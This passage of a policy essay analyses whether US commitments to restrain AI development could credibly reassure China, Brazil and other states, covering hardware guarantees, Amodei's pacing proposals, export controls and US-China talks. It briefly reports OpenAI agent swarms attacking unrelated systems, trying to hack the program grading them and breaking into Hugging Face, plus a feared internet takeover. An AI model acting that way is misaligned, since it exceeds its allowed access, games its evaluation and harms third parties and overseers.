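Part of the guarantee could be built into the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a tamper-resistant processor on each AI chip that could prove how its owner had used the chip, or block forbidden uses. Countries that feared a hidden backdoor could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the outputs differed. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one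 of a thousand compromised devices. Patell and Guest caution that the technology might still need several years of development.

They also consider building the restriction into weapons, such as an "active shield" that can fire only in response to an attack. Active shields would reassure rivals only if they made up much of the American arsenal and nobody could trick the weapons about who had attacked whom. A missile that disables itself inside a rival's borders would be simpler, because it needs to establish only its own position. The United States could also build a system that locks or destroys important American assets if it strikes first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return automatically if a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

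Tools like these could also be misused. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments can help with extortion, since an actor can use it to bind itself to threats as well as promises. Patell and Guest also worry that adversaries might pressure the United States into commitments that go well beyond respecting those adversaries' sovereignty.

### How much reassurance rivals need

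Patell and Guest do not conclude that restraint is hopeless, because real rivals are unsure whether anyone will gain a decisive advantage and how the winner would use it. Rivals might also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case a commitment would only have to last until they caught up.

Such doubts can have a large effect. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be that state, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then end the rival's independence. The rival's overall chance of losing its independence is 15 percent. If it can tolerate 10 percent, as in the earlier calculation, the United States can keep the peace by reducing the last figure from 60 to 40 percent, which is much easier than proving its goodwill beyond doubt.

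In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon gives reasons to doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a rival from smuggling small bombs into the attacker's cities. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed rival could still inflict damage that no amount of wealth would make trivial, which removes much of the power shift problem. This would help China but not Brazil, which has no nuclear weapons.

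The speed of progress matters too. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects powerful AI to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will. In Powell's terms, Δ would stay small at each step. Mazarr thinks the United States and China trust each other too little for promises of restraint to be enough on their own, but that such promises could provide a baseline for stronger measures. His strategy relies most on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes a similar approach and proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt. Whatever a rival thinks of American promises, it has less reason to attack an industry that would survive.

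Governments' beliefs may matter more than who is right. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection as Fearon that a state can reassure its rivals by leaving itself open to punishment, but only if they believe they could punish it severely enough. Reputations also change slowly, and suspicious audiences can usually find something that fits their suspicions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that many policymakers will dismiss a decisive advantage as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. If they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, they might change their minds and risk even nuclear war to stop it.

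Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider war unlikely, but they find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If so, a leading state that wants to reassure others should also address the fear that it will use force to stop them from catching up.

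### Which results apply to the motive for limits

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States would threaten other countries' survival, so not all of their results apply to a government that wants to know why Washington is proposing limits on AI. The type shift problem fully applies, because a treaty may last for decades and a new president could change how the United States uses it. In the earlier example, an equal cap led the Brazilian government to put the chance that the United States was sincere at 56 percent, which was high enough to sign if Brazil could gain as much as it could lose. If Brazil also saw a 20 percent chance that a sincere United States would turn protectionist, the chance that the United States was sincere and would remain so would fall to about 45 percent, and Brazil should not sign.

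The power shift problem applies only if the protectionist state has a large prize to gain from a later breach. A government that wants export earnings will still need foreign customers after it becomes more powerful, and they can punish it by buying elsewhere. Its prize stays closer to 10 than to 100, so the cap can still reveal its motive. A government that hopes to use its lead to dominate other countries is in the position that Patell and Guest describe, and would accept the cap as a temporary loss.

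Their finding that both kinds of state make the same promises also depends on the threat of war. In their game, an aggressive government makes a promise because its rival will attack if it doesn't. Washington would face no such attack if it declined to reassure Brazil, so a returnable deposit could reveal its motive as well as bind it. If a breach were worth 100 and the deposit were 101, a protectionist state would lose at least 1 by breaking the cap and 2 by keeping it, so it would rather not take part. A sincere state would still gain 4. But the deposit would be more than eight times the value of the lead that the cap takes away, and even a sincere government might hesitate to put down so much if a successor could forfeit it.

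The limits might also prevent the shift in power. Patell and Guest set aside agreements that would stop any state from gaining a decisive advantage. A low enough common ceiling on training could be such an agreement, whereas a closed list of American licensees would let those companies keep advancing while everyone else stopped. The pessimistic argument is therefore much stronger against the list. It would also apply to the ceiling if the United States could break it and gain decisive power before inspectors noticed.

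## The view inside leading states that self-restraint gives away too much

Even if a leading state could make its restraint believable, its leaders might not want to. In the United States, the president, Congress and the AI companies would all have some say over a costly signal, and many of them think it would give away too much. That objection may be right as policy, but it does not show that signals fail. Other governments would learn nothing from a measure that every leading state could easily take, so any useful signal will have opponents who can point to what the state would give up.

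### The charge that limits hand the lead to China

The American debate sharpened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs the US company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Elliot Leavy (2026) sided instead with President Trump, who had been posting that week about winning at AI.

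The case against one country slowing down alone is strong. Chinese models trail American ones by perhaps three to eight months. If a limit stopped American companies from advancing for a year but did not bind Chinese ones, China would probably take the lead, and Washington could not count on Beijing to pause then. If the United States later asked for limits, it would be in second place and have less to offer or threaten.

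Some officials also doubt that American restraint would earn anything in return. In a Council on Foreign Relations essay on Trump's talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, the State Department's former lead expert on arms control with Russia sees little willingness in Beijing to make robust commitments on AI safety and keep them.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, makes a different objection. He asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*), and he described the fear of AI as "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had set off the new push for reform, and Sacks suggested that it was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). When Amodei proposed legislation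 in November, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) likened coordinated slowing to a cartel that wants an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

A sceptical state would draw opposite conclusions from these two objections. If limits hand China the lead, the United States would lose a great deal by accepting them, which would be strong evidence of its sincerity. But accepting them is no evidence of sincerity if they amount to regulatory capture, because the companies that propose them profit. Both objections could be true of the same rule, since it could help Anthropic against American start-ups while hurting the United States against China.

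The worked example with the equal cap shows when the first objection makes a signal fail. In that example, a sincere state gave up a lead worth 12, avoided a danger worth 6, and gained 10 from being believed. But if China kept building the same systems, an American cap would avoid only part of the danger. A sincere government would still gain overall if the American cap alone removed more than a third of the danger. If it removed less, the sincere government would refuse the cap along with the protectionist one, and the signal would fail. Doubt about Chinese promises can also make the signal fail, because it lowers the value of being believed. If that value fell below 6, even a sincere government would refuse a cap that removed the whole danger.

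Analysts disagree about how much an American slowdown would achieve alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements between two AI powers, warns that one country's pacing rules can raise the risk to the world. In that model, one-sided restraint leaves a country exposed and mutual restraint benefits both, but racing by both is also a stable outcome. The objection about the lead is therefore a good reason to make a cap conditional on Chinese acceptance, but a much weaker reason to reject a cap that binds both countries from the same day.

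The charge of capture does more damage, but only to some signals. It applies well to a closed list of licences but poorly to a common ceiling, because the leading companies would hit the ceiling first.

Sacks's question about permission is a demand for a costly signal, and critics of the industry with quite different politics make the same demand. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarks that Amodei is very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Delaying it would be an informative sacrifice, since the money is worth most to a company that plans to race. It is harder to ask a company to slow down alone. A single company that stopped would lose its place to competitors and remove little of the danger, for the same reason that a single country would.

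The Trump administration is less strict about chips than about its lead in general. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its powerful H200 processors to China. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), the administration argued that the sales would raise American chip-makers' market share and preserve the American lead in hardware. A protectionist government could have allowed the sales for the same competitive reasons.

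### Slowing at home while keeping chips from China

Amodei shares the fear of falling behind but still wants to slow down, for two reasons. The first is that AI systems have begun to build their own successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress has sped up drastically since about the summer. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

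The September essay sets out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
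3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm it.

Dario Amodei argues in an essay that any slowdown in democracies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. Shultz (2026) quotes this rule in a critical article, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If American companies slowed by more than their lead, Amodei argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the same risks the Americans were trying to prevent. Even if nothing went wrong, those projects could enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven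 drones.

Amodei therefore also wants to protect the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his essay he asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres outside China. He also asks for better security at AI companies and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model.

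Amodei sees no contradiction here, because the lead would give the United States time to be cautious. An eight-month lead gives American companies up to eight months to test and repair their models before anyone overtakes them. Chip controls lengthen the lead and so allow a longer slowdown.

Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but a lead of three to eight months is too short to provide that. The rest of the time has to come from a longer lead or an agreement with China, and the measures that lengthen the lead may make an agreement harder to reach.

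In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) keeps this combination, calling for the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He instead proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit might be a 60-to-90-day wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

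Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises the reply on China as saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, all three of which concern chips.

The September essay promises that coordinated pacing would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the American lead. That promise helps the plan in Washington, but it makes the plan poor evidence of sincerity in Beijing, because a protectionist government could adopt the same plan.

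A slowdown that stays within a state's lead can still signal sincerity if it uses up nearly all of that lead. Suppose the lead is eight months long and worth 12 to a protectionist state, or 1.5 per month. To gain 10 from being believed, that state would give up six months but not seven. Now suppose chip controls restore half of what any state, sincere or protectionist, loses by slowing down. A protectionist state would then lose only 6 by giving up all eight months, so it would be willing to do so, and even a slowdown that long would not show sincerity.

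Export controls are expensive for Americans as well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, cites a report that restrictions would cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter. Anthropic has given up customers. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said it was the only frontier developer to refuse service to firms anywhere in the world with majority owners in restricted regions such as China. A state or company would also accept such losses just to guard a lead, so they show how much the United States cares about staying ahead but are little evidence of whether it would give up its lead for safety.

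It is also uncertain how much the controls extend the American lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation, and an analyst who thought the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use scarce computing power more efficiently. A large lead also carries risk. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American advantage could make China think its chance to act is disappearing, the situation in which Powell's model predicts preventive war.

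Amodei's policy may still be a reasonable way to gain time. If American companies use the months well, their models will be safer whatever Beijing thinks of the motive. But the third step needs China's agreement, and the first two give China little reason to believe that the United States would ever let it catch up.

### Using trade to reach a mutual deal

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones at reasoning. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that the rational response was to collaborate. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they still want a mutual deal, but they argue that China will refuse any pacing agreement that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle trade.

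If they are right about China, Amodei's third step will fail on his terms, because an agreement that slowed both countries equally while the United States kept its advantage in chips would keep China second while it was in force.

A trade threat and better terms would each help persuade China to accept a deal, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that racing on is worth 5 to China, a deal at equal strength is worth 4, and a deal that keeps it in second place is worth 1. China would refuse both deals. If refusing also brought trade restrictions that China counted as a loss of 2, racing on would be worth only 3, so China would accept the equal deal but still refuse the other. To make China accept second place, the United States would have to threaten a loss of more than 4. That threat would be harder to believe because the harsher restrictions would presumably also hurt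 American companies more.

The threat is not evidence of American motives, since a protectionist government would be equally willing to threaten a rival to stop it from advancing. The terms of the deal are better evidence, because a protectionist state that offered equal strength would be giving up the lead it wanted to protect. Such an offer would therefore be a costly signal, provided that China could verify that the United States would carry it out. The threat may also make that signal less clear. If China signed to avoid losing trade, its signature would not show whether it had come to trust the United States, and it might leave the deal as soon as the pressure eased.

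Equality also has a drawback unrelated to commercial advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that an agreement between equals holds only if a country that secretly broke it would need a long lead to win, which would give the other time to respond. If a short lead were enough, each country would have to fear a sudden breach by the other. An American could oppose equality for this reason without being a protectionist, but the same reasoning gives China grounds to fear an American lead.

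Pressure can produce a deal only if the other side expects relief in return, and American politics makes relief hard to promise. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Democratic senators were pressing Trump over his dealings with China on the day he met Xi in September 2026. By November, many Republicans were signalling support for tighter chip controls too, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. A president required by law to enforce such controls might be unable to trade them away. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them robustly, and predicts something in between.

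Chinese officials may also doubt that coordination with a stronger rival ends well. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026), a columnist recalls reminding a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took over ten years after the Cuban missile crisis to work up to nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that it had not ended well for the Soviet Union.

### How domestic opposition changes a signal

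Opposition at home can help a sceptical state interpret a signal. Outsiders find it hard to judge how much the leading state would give up by accepting a limit, but American chip-makers, hawkish senators and White House advisers know a good deal about it. If they oppose a cap, they probably stand to lose something from it. A foreign government has more reason to ask what the largest AI companies would gain from a cap if they welcome it, as the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed Amodei's first essay.

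Opposition also makes it less likely that a government will adopt a limit for show. In the earlier calculation, an equal cap raised the Brazilian government's estimate that the United States was sincere from 30 to 56 percent. Suppose instead that a cap has powerful enemies in Congress. Of the 90 percent of sincere governments that would have adopted it, half now fail, which leaves 45 percent. Protectionist governments have less reason to fight so hard for a pretence, and only 5 percent of them succeed, down from 30. If the United States adopts the cap under these conditions, the chance that it is sincere becomes

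(0.3 × 0.45) / (0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.135 / 0.17 ≈ 0.79.

A refusal is weaker evidence of insincerity when opposition is strong, because many sincere governments would also have lost the vote. It now lowers the Brazilian estimate only to about 20 percent, compared with about 6 percent without much opposition. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's November proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. If Congress rejects them, foreign governments should not conclude that every American who spoke of safety was pretending.

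This extra credibility depends on the fight being hard mainly for governments that do not care about safety. A protectionist government with a large majority might push a cap through as easily as a sincere one, and passing it would then be little better evidence of sincerity than a flat payment.

Opponents who fail to block the cap can still campaign against it, cut the inspectors' funding, or win the next election and repeal it. If the Brazilian government saw a 40 percent chance that a hard-won cap would not survive, it would put the chance that the United States was sincere and the cap would last at about 48 percent, just below the 50 percent at which it would sign. If the cap passed with little resistance, the chance of sincerity would be 56 percent, and a 10 percent risk of repeal would lower the combined chance to about 50 percent.

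The legal form of a commitment affects how strongly it signals sincerity and how long it is likely to last. An American president can announce a limit alone, but a successor can drop it just as quickly. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so it would have to win over some of the people who now think restraint helps China. Their votes would be better evidence of sincerity than a president's signature and would make withdrawal less likely, although presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties without asking the Senate again.

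## The view from states that suspect the limits are meant to hold them back

American opponents of restraint say it would hand the lead to China. But many Chinese officials and commentators think American talk of restraint is meant to stop China from catching up. They point to Washington's restrictions on Chinese access to chips since 2022, and to what American officials have written about their own aims.

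### The record behind the suspicion

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. Earlier policy had aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in October 2023, after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and again in December 2024.

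The department justified these controls on military grounds, such as the use of supercomputers to design weapons. It did not claim that they would make AI safer, so they are not an example of a false safety claim. But they show that Washington will use its control of a technology to hold a rival back, and sceptics expect it to use AI limits the same way.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, in January 2025, extended the controls to most of the world and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. The rule initially limited each middle-tier country to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. Cloud companies with a general licence had to keep at least three-quarters of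 their AI computing power in the top tier and could put no more than 7 percent of it in any one middle-tier country.

Brazil and India were in the middle tier, and no country in Africa or Latin America was in the top tier. The rule worked much like the closed list of licences in the opening example, because a country's place depended mainly on its relations with Washington, and careful handling of AI would not by itself have moved it up.

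In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. One reason it gave was that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The news was welcome in Brazil and India, but it also showed how quickly one president can reverse another's policy.

The Trump administration has said in official documents that it aims for dominance in AI. An executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The AI Action Plan, published that July, called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Foreign governments have reason to give these statements more weight than promises of safety, because a government that wanted their trust would lose some of it by publishing them. This is so even though officials wrote the texts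 largely for Americans, and a promise of dominance is as easy to write as a promise of safety.

### The dispute of September 2026

The quarrel over Amodei's slowdown essay began on September 8, a few days before the essay appeared. Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

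China's commerce ministry replied the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said that distillation was a common practice and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson called the accusations further proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but also offered constructive talks on AI risks on the basis of equality and mutual benefit.

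Stan reported that the commerce ministry had called Amodei's essay, published on September 12, further proof of American hegemony. But the quoted words closely match the ministry's statement of September 9, which Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry was therefore probably talking about the American government's distillation accusations, not a company's essay.

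The foreign ministry responded to the essay on September 14, and *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026) gives the Chinese text of the exchange. A reporter asked about the calls for a slowdown and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work for AI that is open, inclusive and beneficial to everyone. Guo added that spreading various "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance.

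*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quotes the English version as "fearmongering", a harsher word. The Chinese phrase could refer to warnings about China, warnings about AI, or both. Guo didn't name Amodei and neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, which left the ministry free to negotiate one later.

The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, was blunter, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the tabloid saw an attempt to curb Chinese development through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", and to exclude China from global AI governance. It also argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

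The same newspaper interviewed three Chinese researchers for a report that People's Daily Online republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, called the essay contradictory because Amodei accepted that pacing AI worldwide would need Chinese cooperation, but also wanted to slow China down by restricting chips, computing power and models. The report quoted Amodei's prediction that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

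Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that AI companies profit from making their technology sound dangerous. If governments believe AI will decide national security, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value and keeps competitors out. Liu still said people should take the long-term risks seriously. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese open-source models, which compete with its own on cost and performance.

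Xiang's objection is the hardest to answer because it relies on Amodei's stated aim rather than a guess about hidden motives. Xiao's is more speculative. Anthropic has given up Chinese customers, although it could gain more from weaker competitors than it lost in sales. All three researchers were speaking to a state-backed newspaper, and Chinese developers would benefit from looser chip controls whatever Amodei's motives were.

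### Why a company's essay was read as state policy

Experts interviewed for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, thought that US AI companies and officials shared one goal, to contain China. Chinese commentators could have concluded instead that Amodei's essay did not represent Washington, since he holds no public office and Trump quickly dismissed the idea of slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Qi compared the essay with remarks by House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted to stay ahead.

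Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that companies were calling for a slowdown because they had seen Chinese models improve quickly and wanted others to slow down while they continued. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

They understandably connected the essay with the government. Four days after American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, Amodei had used it to ask Washington to act against the practice and to strengthen existing chip controls. He was therefore endorsing existing policy on China, though he disagreed with Trump about the speed of American development. Chinese military analysts had read AlphaGo the same way years earlier.

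But this interpretation is difficult to disprove. If calling for a slowdown and refusing one both show a wish to contain China, nothing Americans do about their own pace could count against the interpretation. Ma's prediction is more useful because it could turn out wrong. If American companies measurably slowed down while Chinese ones did not, Ma would have to explain why.

### A concession joined to a restriction

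Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The News International (*China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026) that Beijing sees irony in an American demand for cooperation alongside limits on the computing power China would need to take part. These limits cause offence and also change what China can infer from the slowdown, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that Chinese officials start with a 30 percent estimate that the United States is sincere. They expect 90 percent of sincere governments to slow their own companies, and half of those to also tighten chip controls on China for fear that it would overtake them during the pause. The officials expect 60 percent of protectionist governments to slow down if they could also tighten the controls, since they would then lose little by pausing. Only 3 percent would slow down without tighter controls.

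If the United States slows down and tightens the controls, the chance that it is sincere becomes

(0.3 × 0.45) / (0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.60) = 0.135 / 0.555 ≈ 0.24.

If it slows down without tightening them, the chance becomes

(0.3 × 0.45) / (0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.03) = 0.135 / 0.156 ≈ 0.87.

The same slowdown thus raises Chinese trust a great deal when it comes alone and slightly lowers it when it comes with a restriction.

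A sincere government may still want the extra time that chip controls provide, but must then choose between a longer pause and a more convincing one. It could reduce this conflict by promising to loosen the controls once China accepts and meets the same limits. A protectionist government would dislike making that promise, because it wants the controls most when China is about to catch up.

Even perfect trust would not make the combination attractive to China. If the Chinese government were certain that the United States was sincere, it would still lose access to chips and would have to decide whether the reduction in danger was worth that loss. So if China rejects a proposal of this kind, Americans can't tell from the rejection whether China doubts their motives or dislikes the terms.

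### What Beijing accepted in the same month

While the state media were attacking the essay, Chinese and American officials were preparing to talk. They held a first exchange on AI alongside trade negotiations in New York, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent said on September 20 that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

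Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on September 26 that the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

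Two days later Guo said China was ready to continue these exchanges. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a Japanese-language report, Guo also says the United Nations should have the central role in AI governance.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, explained to Lim and Kok why the two countries could agree to the channel in the middle of a quarrel. It requires only that they recognise a shared vulnerability, not that they already trust each other, and it could help them establish the facts early in a crisis. Neither country gives up any of its lead by agreeing to it, so signing reveals almost nothing about motive. A protectionist government would also want to hear about a rogue AI system in China.

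A state could reveal more about its motives by using the channel than by agreeing to it. A government that promptly reported a dangerous failure at one of its best laboratories would embarrass that company and give its rivals an argument for outside control. There are reasons to doubt that either side would do this. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They also note that the plan leaves out private companies. When about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company was better placed than the US government to know what had happened.

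In early October, after talking to people involved on both sides, the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian published *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on what the next round of China-US AI talks should cover. The first task is to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second is to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what it must share and what happens if it does not. The third is to place AI governance in a broader framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice. The article also includes a suggestion by Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, that California could build trust first while the federal government moves slowly.

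### What the November round produced

Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would be used to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi there, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. The new rules also covered data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power.

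On the same day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

After the US-China summit, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement was narrower, covering only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

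The military pledge could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it limits only how armed forces use AI and leaves both countries free to develop it as fast as they can. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the pledge has nothing to do with competition, and American laboratories need to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Neither announcement included a common scale of risks or a duty to report incidents, the first two items on Yuyuan Tantian's list.

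China entered talks despite the new restrictions, so restricting the state that receives a signal does not rule out negotiation. It probably does affect what that state will agree to, since everything Beijing accepted in the autumn left Chinese companies free to catch up.

Bessent also said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy with a licence, because China was building its own chip industry. If he is right, relaxing the controls might now be worth less to Beijing than its complaints suggest.

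### States outside both camps

Most governments have no part in the dialogue between Washington and Beijing, and they had little part in earlier rule-making. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none.

At the summit India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that some countries and companies regard AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret, whereas India believes AI will benefit the world only if it is shared. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the summit that when a few actors control algorithms and digital infrastructure, the result is domination. He wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance because every country belongs to it.

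African governments have focused on getting the means to build AI. The African Union adopted a continental strategy in 2024 that puts development first, and African countries proposed a $60 billion AI fund in Kigali in 2025. A cap on frontier training would not bind any of them soon. A rule like the three-tier one would threaten them more, because it would ration the chips they need for ordinary uses such as medicine and farming.

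China objects to an agreement that would keep it second, while Brazil and most African countries could accept being far behind for years if the rules let them catch up later. These countries also have less power than China to change a bad agreement. The United States and China might well agree on a limit that suited them both, then restrict chip sales to everyone else to stop a third country from exceeding it.

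The United States already opposes the UN route. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, and in February 2026 it approved the members' appointment by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. A government that thinks Washington wants to write the rules alone will treat that vote as stronger evidence than any speech.

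China presents itself as the alternative. In 2024 it sponsored a UN resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 countries as co-sponsors, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation that might have its headquarters in Shanghai. Its companies release many strong models that anyone can download.

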